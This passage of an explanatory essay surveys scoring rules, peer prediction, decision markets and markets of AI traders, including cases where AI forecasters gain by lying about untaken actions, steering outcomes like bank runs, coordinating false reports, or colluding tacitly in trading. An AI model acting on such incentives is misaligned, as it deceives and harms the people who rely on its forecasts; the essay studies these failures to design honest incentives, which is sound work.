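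Peer prediction worked best on subjects where outside checks are often available. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. If so, peer prediction may be least reliable on contested questions, where buyers have few other ways to check an answer.

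### What the best equilibrium rules out

Early peer prediction had a serious problem with coordinated lying. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically wasn't the equilibrium that paid best. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. Workers on a flat wage were more honest. As Lehmann notes, the game made coordination easy and honesty effortless. A flat wage might therefore do worse on a task that takes research.

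Qiu and colleagues' first theorem covers the simplest form of coordination. If both contract reviewers always report "no flaw," neither report helps predict the other, and each reviewer earns zero instead of $2.76.

But the theorem allows other strategies to earn as much as honesty. Suppose both reviewers say "flaw" when they find none and "no flaw" when they find one. An expert that has learned this code can predict one reviewer from the other just as well, so the reviewers still earn $2.76, but a buyer who takes their reports literally gets every finding backward. The expert might be able to learn the code from its three examples. A buyer who asked a few questions with known answers would discover it too.

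Chen et al. prove in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that models that adjust their answers under a related method settle into a truthful equilibrium. The method has a similar gap, because the proof covers only one way of adjusting, and agents that coordinate in advance could start from a different point.

Participants can also earn more than the honest payment by reporting something other than their findings. Suppose half of all contracts have an even number of pages, and both reviewers report a flaw in exactly those. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, and each reviewer earns 100 × ln(1/0.5) = $69.31 per contract, 25 times the honest payment. Qiu and colleagues' theorem rules this out only by assuming that a report depends solely on the participant's own answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges the same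 limitation for an earlier family of schemes.

Copies of one model can produce a similar result without coordinating or lying. Suppose two copies wrongly believe that every arbitration clause is a flaw, and 20% of contracts have one. They always agree, so they earn $160.94 when they report a flaw and $22.31 when they don't, an average of about $50 per contract. Under the theorem, a report is honest if it matches the participant's own answer, even if that answer is wrong. A buyer who fills a panel with copies of one model may therefore pay the most for their shared mistakes.

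An agent with unique knowledge has the opposite problem. It earns nothing for revealing what it knows if none of that is related to what anyone else will say. An agent that has found the only evidence of a fraud may be in this position.

Qiu and colleagues directly tested deception in groups of four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants generally did better, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive participant would on average have raised its score by switching to honesty alone. That protects against a participant acting alone, but one operator could control all three deceptive accounts and keep them deceptive. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, diverse groups to make collusion harder,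 but in their slides they describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions."

### Slashing whoever disagrees

Many systems that slash deposits use the cruder rule of punishing anyone who votes against the majority. Examples include token votes on Polymarket outcomes and TRUST, a proposed system for auditing the reasoning of AI models (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026).

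TRUST splits a model's reasoning into steps and sends each one to a panel of computer programs, language models or human experts, depending on the step's difficulty. Auditors deposit tokens and vote without seeing each other's votes. A step passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. In the worked example, a human auditor earns 6 tokens for a "correct" vote and may lose 8 for an "incorrect" one. The chance of losing tokens for an "incorrect" vote is 35% for an auditor with a perfect reputation and rises to 50% for one with the worst.

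Huang and colleagues assume that honest human auditors are right 70% of the time, and calculate that even those with the worst reputation earn 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 tokens per step. But they define an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus, so they are treating agreement with the panel as being right.

On a panel of five auditors with equal stakes, four might ask the same chatbot, which misses an error, while the fifth reads the step carefully and finds it. The step passes four votes to one. The four careless auditors earn 6 tokens each, while the careful one loses between 2.8 and 4 tokens on average. Her reputation also falls, which makes her next dissent riskier. This scenario is plausible, since *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) warns that people paid to label data increasingly use language models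 to do it.

Larger payments don't help. Let x be the chance that the panel will agree with an auditor's honest opinion, R the reward, P the penalty, and s the chance of slashing after an incorrect vote. The auditor's expected gain from voting honestly instead of the other way is

(2x − 1)(R + sP).

This is negative whenever x is below one half, and raising R or P then only increases the loss from voting honestly. An auditor who cares about tokens should vote for the verdict she expects to win.

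The two-thirds threshold can even punish an honest majority. A panel of five needs four votes to pass a step, so a step with three votes in favor and two against fails. If the verdict counts as the consensus, the three who approved the step risk being slashed. This could happen often under the 2026 paper's assumptions, in which 10% of human auditors always vote incorrectly and the rest are right 70% of the time. Each auditor then votes correctly 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. By the paper's own formula, a sound step gets the four votes it needs only 39% of the time, not the 84.7% that the paper reports.

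With those numbers, an honest auditor with a perfect reputation expects 1.84 tokens for approving a sound step and 4.61 for rejecting it. Auditors who noticed this would start rejecting everything, which would make rejection an even safer bet.

Huang and colleagues also calculate that an honest auditor has less than a one in 10⁸⁰ chance of ending a day without a profit. That figure assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, but the four who asked the same chatbot did not. The 2026 paper acknowledges that errors may be correlated and suggests choosing auditors from different model families.

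Some dissenters would do better under peer prediction than under a majority rule. The contract reviewer who found a flaw expected the other reviewer to disagree 60% of the time, and she still gained by reporting it. But the buyer had to know how often reviewers find flaws and how often they agree, while a majority rule only requires counting votes.

TRUST's proposed market for data labels has a safeguard that doesn't depend on agreement among participants. It includes some items whose correct labels are already known and uses them to measure each person's accuracy. A careful dissenter can show that she is accurate on those items, provided that they resemble the disputed ones and other participants can't identify them.

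## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a forecast of a bank run can make the run more likely, because depositors may read it and withdraw their money. The proofs that scoring rules and markets reward honest forecasts assume that the forecasts aren't performative.

It isn't even obvious what an honest performative forecast would be. If depositors react, the probability that a forecaster believed before publishing may be wrong afterward. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask whether a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the forecaster's belief once it is public. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability r that a certain bank will suffer a run, and the real probability then becomes

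f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last part is zero when r is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those three forecasts is correct once readers have reacted to it. A forecast of 70% raises the real probability to 71.8%, so it ends up 1.8 percentage points too low.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction above 70% triggers the care and turns out too high, and any other prediction turns out too low.

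### Why predictable outcomes pay more

Under the quadratic rule, as shown earlier, a forecaster who reports r when the real probability is p expects a payment of 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². A performative forecast changes p, so she gains by pushing p toward 0 or 1. An honest forecast earns 0.75 on average when p is 50%, 0.91 when it is 90% and 0.99 when it is 99%. Other strictly proper rules create a similar incentive, because the curve of expected payments for honest reports bends upward and is therefore highest at p = 0, p = 1 or both.

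In the bank example, an honest forecast of 60% scores 0.76, while honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each score 0.91. The AI can expect a higher score, 0.946, by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain, which makes the real probability 94.6%. In the hospital example, the highest-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so the patients face the higher risk of death.

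A trader in a market has the same incentive. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of launching on time, and the market price moves that chance a fifth of the way toward the price, perhaps because a high price attracts staff to the project. The only fixed point is 70%. In the automated market used earlier, with b = 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, a trader who stops at 70 cents expects to make $8.23. If she pushes the price to 75 cents, she overpays for the last contracts, but the higher price makes an on-time launch more likely, which raises the value of all her other contracts. She then expects to make $8.69, and the market price is 75 cents when the chance of an on-time launch is only 71%.

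A payer who knows which outcome is bad can counteract the incentive. The newspaper could deduct a fixed sum from the AI's payment whenever a run happens. This wouldn't distort the report of a forecaster who can't influence the outcome, because her report doesn't change the expected deduction. If the deduction equals the largest payment under the quadratic rule, the AI's best report drops to about 2%, which brings the real probability down to about 8%. The report is still somewhat dishonest, but it now errs in a safer direction by understating the risk.

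### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where the forecaster scores better by reporting something else. If the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range.

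They also limit the size of the error. Let L be the most that the real probability can move for each unit of change in the report. For an event with two outcomes, under the quadratic rule, the best report satisfies

|r − f(r)| ≤ L × |r − 0.5|,

so the error is at most L/2. In the product example L is 0.2, and the error can't exceed 10 percentage points. The best report there is 76.7%, which makes the real chance 71.3%. If L were 0.4, the best report would be 100%, with a real chance of 82%. With n outcomes, the distance between the reported list of probabilities and the true one is at most L√((n − 1)/n).

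The logarithmic rule does better, at least in the worst case. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound for it that works out at about 0.22L, or 4.5 points when L is 0.2. The rule also never makes false certainty the best report, because the penalty for being wrong would then be infinite.

In simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to putting 7 percentage points on the wrong outcome. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the 948 cases. The simulations used random, linear relationships between forecasts and outcomes, so we can't use them to estimate how large the errors would be for real bank runs or elections.

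For events with two outcomes, a payer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but such rules have very uneven stakes. Suppose L is 0.2 and the payer wants the error to stay within one percentage point. With an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use, the same small misreport costs the forecaster about 22,000 times as much when the probability is 75% as when it is 25%. They prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. A human expert would hardly care about misreports at the low-stakes end of the range, and a model trained on the rule might learn little there.

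With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship with a given L. However, the error proven to be unavoidable is tiny, a distance of about 0.003 when L is 0.2. The theorem leaves open how small the best scoring rule could make the error.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers adding audits. Suppose an auditor catches a misreport with a probability equal to the square of its size. In the product example, the payer would need a fine of 3.4 times the gap between the best and worst scores to lower the forecaster's report from 76.7% to 71%. No finite fine would lower it to 70%, because the auditor almost never catches a very small exaggeration.

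Chan also models forecasts that weaken themselves, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. The forecaster then understates the favorite's chances instead of exaggerating them, so a payer who doesn't know how people will react can't tell which way to correct for the bias. Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit. That removes any reward for steering the outcome, but the auditor has to know what an honest forecast would have been. Chan is also unsure how anyone could penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

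### Markets with many small traders

A market can reduce the problem by spreading influence among many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader submits one forecast, and the price is the average of the forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the money. The price influences the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a trader's error is at most her share of the money times the bound for a single forecaster. If L is 0.2, a trader with 1% of the money will be within a tenth of a percentage point of the real probability, while one with half the money could be off by 5 points. If every trader has a small share of the money, the price is close to a fixed point.

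The result depends on no trader having much influence over the price. One large trader can distort the price even if everyone else is honest, and then the small traders' own forecasts are more accurate than the price. Many real markets are thin enough for one account to supply a large share of the money. The model also assumes that all traders know how the price affects the outcome, and it doesn't cover repeated trading or private information.

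Even an honest price can lead to a bad outcome. In the bank example, a market of small traders could settle at 10% or at 90%, and either price would be correct. Small traders have no reason to steer the market toward a run or away from one.

An operator who divides her money among a hundred accounts is still one large trader. Separate operators whose agents all use the same model are a harder case. Each agent has little influence and gains almost nothing by exaggerating. But if a developer trains the model on the combined profits of all these agents, training rewards whatever they achieve together, including changing the outcome.

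### Forecasts used to choose an action

A forecast often affects the outcome because somebody acts on it. If a patient's risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital could ask for a separate forecast under each condition, because the correct answers stay the same whichever it chooses.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. If we know only which things can influence which, the guarantee holds only if the conditions account for every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a grim prediction also led families to refuse other treatments, the hospital would need to include those treatments in the conditions too.

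Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to mislead, because the chooser takes only one action and never learns whether the other forecast was right. In an example from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010), action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 25%. The chooser takes whichever action has the higher forecast and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic rule.

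If the forecaster is honest, the chooser takes A, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693. If she instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the chooser takes B, and her expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie raises her expected score but halves the chooser's chance of success. Her forecast for B was accurate, and nobody tests her false forecast for A. At $100 per point of score, she can expect to earn about $13 more by lying.

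The forecaster in the hospital has the same temptation. Deaths are easier to predict without the extra care, because the 90% risk without it is closer to certainty than the 20% risk with it. She does best by truthfully reporting a 90% risk without the care and falsely claiming that the risk is even higher with it.

Othman and Sandholm prove that if the chooser always takes the action with the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) gives a single forecaster good incentives. Boeken and colleagues extend this negative result to cases where the payer doesn't know how the chooser decides. In those cases, no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest is proper, even for the forecast of the action the chooser takes.

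A decision market replaces the single forecaster with traders. A company choosing between two candidates for chief executive might open a market for each one, on what its sales will be if it hires that candidate. It would then hire the candidate with the higher sales forecast and cancel all trades in the other market. Othman and Sandholm show that traders who use an automated market maker can gain by exaggerating.

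Suppose A's price is correct at 50%, while B's price is 5% and one trader knows that it should be 25%. If she corrects B to 25%, the company still chooses A and cancels her trades, so she earns nothing. If she pushes B up to 51%, the company chooses B. With b = 100, she then expects to make $8.41, because 51% is still a better forecast of B than 5% was. She therefore has an incentive to push B's price too high, since she can profit from her information only if the company chooses B.

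### Ways to pay for honest advice

The chooser can give every forecast a chance of being tested by sometimes taking the less promising action. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011, in a result Hudson discusses, that accurate conditional forecasts are possible if every action has some chance of being chosen. As with random checks on answers, rarer tests require larger payments, so a company that chooses the worse-looking option 5% of the time multiplies the payments on that option by 20. The trader above then expects to earn $22.51 by correcting B's price to 25%, whichever option the company favors, and less by moving it to any other price.

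Choosing at random also makes the company's decisions worse. In this example, its chance of success falls by 1.25 percentage points because it takes B one time in twenty. Traders' gains and losses on B are also 20 times larger, which would deter cautious traders. A hospital can't withhold useful care at random to test a forecast. Hudson adds that people may not be able to commit to a random choice or know the exact probabilities they are using. Making the bad action very rare doesn't help much when training a model, because the model then needs an enormous amount of data to learn anything about that action.

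A second approach, from Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2020, is to pay the forecaster in proportion to the chooser's benefit. If she gets $100 for a success, she expects $50 if the chooser takes A and $25 if the chooser takes B, so she wants A chosen. But she earns the same $50 whether she reports 50% for A or 99%, so the chooser gets a good recommendation but can't rely on the probability she reports.

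Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a payment from a strictly proper scoring rule, kept too small to make the worse action attractive. Here the actions differ by $25, so the chooser could add a quadratic score worth up to $20. An honest forecaster then earns $65 on average, while one who steers the chooser to B expects at most $41.25. The chooser needs to know in advance roughly how much better the best action is, and if the two actions are nearly equal, the added payment has to be close to zero. She also has to put a value on every outcome, which is hard in a complicated decision. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the chooser wants or her ability to report it.

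Boeken and colleagues offer another solution for forecasts that apply to many similar cases. Instead of paying for a high score, the payer penalizes only the gap between the forecast and what happened. Suppose the forecast for an action is f, and it succeeds in a share s of n cases. The estimated penalty is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, because the observed share will differ a little from the true probability even when the forecast is right. If the forecast is 20% and the action succeeds in 25 cases out of 100, the penalty is 0.0025 − 0.0019 = 0.0006. The penalty for an honest forecast averages zero whether the event is a coin toss or nearly certain, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the world more predictable.

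This approach suits a hospital better than an election, which happens only once. It removes the reward for lying about an action that nobody takes, but it doesn't penalize the lie. It also removes much of the reward for learning more, because a forecaster who gives every patient the hospital's average risk would incur no penalty on average. An ordinary scoring rule would give a higher score to a forecaster who could tell the patients apart.

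### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids the problem in Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. Each receives her own score from a strictly proper rule minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the chooser toward a more predictable action, everybody's score rises and the gains cancel out.

The chooser also has to decide what to do when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the chooser believes the more favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. The scores below use the logarithmic rule, at $100 per point.

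| What they report | Action taken | Ann's expected payment | Ben's expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | A | $0 | $0 |
| Ann reports 20% for A, Ben is honest | A | −$22.31 | $22.31 |
| Ann reports 60% for B, Ben is honest | B | −$25.26 | $25.26 |
| Both report 20% for A | B | $0 | $0 |

If Ben is honest, Ann can only lose by lying about an action that the chooser takes. If both understate A, the chooser takes B, but Ann can switch to an honest forecast. The chooser will believe her and take A, and Ann will win $22.31 from Ben. Hudson's proof generalizes this argument by showing that whenever a set of reports leads to the wrong action, at least one forecaster can profit by changing their report. The chooser therefore takes the best action in every equilibrium.

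Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. If there are only two forecasters, the chooser can average their forecasts or pick one forecaster at random and follow that forecaster's advice. The chooser can also search a long list of actions by repeatedly dividing it in half, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions. Detailed lists matter because a forecast can still influence how the chooser carries out a vague action. For example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit might order a cheaper dish because of a gloomy forecast.

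Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let a model improve its score by influencing the chooser. Models trained on their own scores became the most accurate about the actions the chooser took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the chooser's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the chooser's results kept rising.

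In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the chooser. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed more of this behavior, and removed it faster, than taking away the reward for influence. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version stands to gain if the disputed action is taken.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and large differences in knowledge can break the guarantee. Suppose Ben honestly reports a 5% chance for B while Ann knows it is 25%, and they agree about A. If Ann is honest, the chooser takes A and Ann earns nothing. If she reports 51% for B, the chooser takes B, and Ann expects to win $8.41 from Ben. This is the decision-market example again, with Ben's forecast in place of the old price. Hudson's experiments with slightly different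 models didn't produce dishonesty, but they didn't test cases where one forecaster knows much more than the other.

Forecasters can also share a mistake. If Ann and Ben are copies of one model that wrongly puts A at 20%, they agree, and the chooser takes B. Both earn zero, so the payments don't reveal the error.

Collusion is a danger even though the forecasters can't both profit from the scores. An operator who owns both receives a total of zero whatever they report, so she has no reason to prefer honesty. A small outside interest in the decision would be enough to make her lie.

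### When one model advises millions

A model that millions of people consult is more likely than a single newspaper columnist to change an election or cause a bank run. This is true even if the model never publishes a forecast, because its private answers can together have the effect of a public announcement. Under the quadratic rule, if the real probability moves by 1% of any change in a forecaster's report, her best-scoring report is off by at most half a percentage point. If it moves by 40% of the change, her best report can be to claim certainty about an event with an 82% chance, as the product example showed.

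A model's influence on events leads to dishonesty only if something rewards the model for using that influence. The training described earlier, on past events with hidden outcomes, doesn't directly reward it, because the model's answers can't change what has already happened. The risk is greater if developers train a model on live questions and people act on its forecasts before the outcomes are known. Each answer may have a negligible effect, but training changes the model's general tendencies, and a tendency to exaggerate could raise its scores across millions of answers.

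Oesterheld and colleagues show that a model in live training can settle at a fixed point without learning to steer, if each update treats the latest outcomes as given and only moves the forecast toward them. In the bank example, a model that repeatedly adopts the probability its last forecast produced would drift to 10% if it started below 60%, and to 90% if it started above. The model is honest in both cases, but its starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

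Hudson lists several ways steering could arise even if training doesn't directly reward it. A model might search for the answer with the highest expected score, or it might learn to pursue high scores on historical data and keep doing so once its forecasts influence events. Competition could also favor manipulative models if customers choose the model with the best record and a model improves its record by making events more predictable. So far the evidence consists of proofs and toy experiments, and neither Hudson nor Oesterheld and colleagues tested a deployed model.

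Decision markets might also help train groups of agents. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated agents with different information received rewards through a decision market and learned to adapt their choices to the circumstances. This setting is more controlled than a model advising the public, since the designer sets every payment.

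Advice about actions may be the harder problem for widely used models. When decision-makers rely on many independent advisers, someone will probably try an option that others have wrongly dismissed, and its success will expose the mistake. If they all consult one model that underrates the option, nobody tries it, so no data ever contradict the model. Trying the option occasionally in low-stakes cases would help, as would asking an adviser built on a different model.

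## Markets in which many traders are AI

Even naive traders can together produce a good price if their errors cancel out, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the errors of agents built on the same model may not. Agents may also learn from trading that they earn more by competing less.

### What a crowd of copies is worth

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the forecasts cuts the variance of the error to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of what it is for one forecaster. A smaller crowd with independent errors would do equally well, and its size is

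N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of forecasters.

| Correlation of errors | What ten forecasters are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.70, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. This effective number approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so even a million forecasters are equivalent to no more than 1.43. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds.

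### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They put ten copies in a market that used Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the agents traded in random order for three rounds. An agent saw the current price, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the price, a program spent a share of the agent's money equal to the difference, so an agent that was 90% confident at a price of 60 cents spent 30% of its money. Every agent started with $100 and kept its winnings through 50 questions, which gave accurate agents more influence over time.

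The market favored the true answer 67.6% of the time, while a single agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The margin of error on the market's figure is about five points, and other runs with ten honest agents gave 68.0% and 70.4%. So the market probably wasn't worse than one agent, but it was no better. Ten agents with independent errors, each right 70% of the time, would reach the true answer by majority vote about 90% of the time. Increasing the number of agents to 40 made no clear difference.

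Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, a late stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favor the preferred one. They compared saved versions of the same models from before and after this stage.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
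| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest jump in correlation, but before preference training it did little better than guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated. Low correlation isn't useful by itself. Begin and colleagues lowered it to 0.21 by making the Llama agents' answers more random, but accuracy fell to 62%. The larger Tulu model became ten points more accurate as its copies became more alike. Ten copies of the earlier version would count as only 1.9 independent forecasters, so voting probably couldn't make up the difference. Preference training seems to improve the individual trader but leaves additional copies with almost nothing to add.

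Mixing model families helped more. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents worth 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Giving ten Llama agents different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but that gain is within the margin of error.

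The models were small and are now old, with none above 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where models trained on human writing are especially likely to share mistakes. The trading rule was a rough heuristic that made overconfident agents bet heavily, whereas a profit-maximizing trader would buy until the price reached the probability she assigned. The formula for the effective number describes an average of forecasts, which only approximates a market price.

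### Agents told to bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues also told some of the agents to work out the true answer and bet on the other answer. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read each other's arguments before answering again.

| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
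| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate worked better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but worse when most were not. One likely reason is that an agent loses nothing by making a false argument in a debate, while an adversary in the market loses money when it bets against the truth, and so has less to bet on later questions.

In another version, the experimenters programmed adversaries to skip a trade if the true answer already cost more than 65 cents. The adversaries skipped about 45% of their trades, and accuracy with eight adversaries rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, because overturning a confident market is expensive, but the agents were following a rule and didn't choose to hold back. As they describe it, the rule also depends on which answer is true, which a real manipulator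 often wouldn't know.

A market full of adversaries may have done better than a single honest agent because the adversaries were built on the same model as the honest agents. When the honest agents are wrong, the adversaries are usually wrong too, so betting against their own beliefs pushes the price toward the truth. When the honest agents are right, the rule keeps the adversaries out. The result is therefore only weak evidence that markets deter manipulators.

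### Stronger models and real questions

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, even though each model came from a different company. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

This probably overstates how many mistakes they share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so bad luck counts as error. If two people independently estimate the chance that a fair coin lands heads, and are typically off by 15 percentage points, their errors measured this way have a correlation of 0.92, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the coin lands heads. Yet the forecasts of a crowd of such people would average out to the correct 50%. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by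 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake because luck should mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions.

Luck matters less when models judge events that have already happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models from different developers on this task (GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model) and found error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Those figures are closer to what Begin and colleagues found.

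For newer models, the best test is *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic. They gave five models search results for each of 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. They then tried every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

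They scored teams on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since either could replace the other. Diversity therefore improved the scores, but only slightly. Similar forecasts also don't prove that models share mistakes, because accurate forecasters should agree.

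A crowd of models can forecast much less accurately than a market of people. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the models' average forecast had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. Aitchison and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twelve models matched about 900 people in a forecasting tournament, but those people each gave one forecast and did not trade. Some of the market's advantage may come from traders reacting to each other and to news rather than from their diversity.

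Human traders don't have to be a representative sample for their market to work. Men supplied 97% of Kalshi's 2024 election volume and half of the traders were under 30, according to Crane and Strumpf. The money came from communities that voted almost three to one against the candidate the market favored, yet prices showed no obvious bias toward the traders' own politics. A trader who notices a mistake everyone else is making can profit by betting against it, which gives operators a reason to build agents that differ from the rest. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) suggests giving agents different documents to read, because agents with identical evidence make nearly identical forecasts.

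The accuracy of a mixed market depends heavily on whether AI agents make the same mistakes as people. Suppose the price is the average of traders' forecasts weighted by money, all traders are equally accurate, and the correlation between errors is 0.2 among people and 0.7 among AI agents. A large market of people alone is then as accurate as the average of 5 independent forecasters. If AI agents supply a fifth of the money and their errors are uncorrelated with people's, the equivalent number of independent forecasters rises to 6.4, but if they supply half, it falls to 4.4. If the correlation between people's errors and AI agents' errors is instead 0.3, the number is 4.0 with a fifth of the money from AI and 2.7 with half.

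That correlation would rise if people consulted the same models before trading. Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus by comparing forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected from forecasts moving toward the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most traders, so ordinary traders may well rely on the models more.

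### How traders can collude without talking

In tacit collusion, competitors raise their joint profit by competing less aggressively, without any agreement or communication. It can arise among traders who know more than the rest of the market. If two traders know that a contract is too cheap and both buy heavily, they push up the price and leave little profit for each other. If both buy less, the price stays too low and they earn more, at the expense of whoever sells to them.

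The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading on private information shows how much collusion can change traders' profits and the accuracy of prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a version with two informed traders and a fixed pricing rule. When the two compete, the price moves on average two-thirds of the way to the true value, and each trader earns, say, $100 per round. If both cut their orders by a quarter, the price moves only halfway, and each earns $112.50. If one trader then buys more while the other still holds back, the first earns $126.56 and the other earns $84.38.

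A trader who stops cooperating with the other gains $14.06 in that round. If the other trader responds by competing fully, both go back to earning $100 a round, which is $12.50 less than they earned by cooperating. After two such rounds, the trader who stopped cooperating has lost more than it gained. Neither trader has to send a message, because each can see how the price changes.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate, but tries random ones early in training. Two such programs traded an asset whose value they knew, alongside a trader who placed random orders, investors who ignored news about the asset's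 value, and a market maker who set the price.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. The researchers introduced an unexpected order that moved the price, which looked to each program like aggressive trading by the other. After a large move, both programs traded more aggressively for about two rounds, which lowered everyone's profits, and then held back again. They did not respond to small moves. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers hid the previous price, which the programs needed to tell whether to punish each other.

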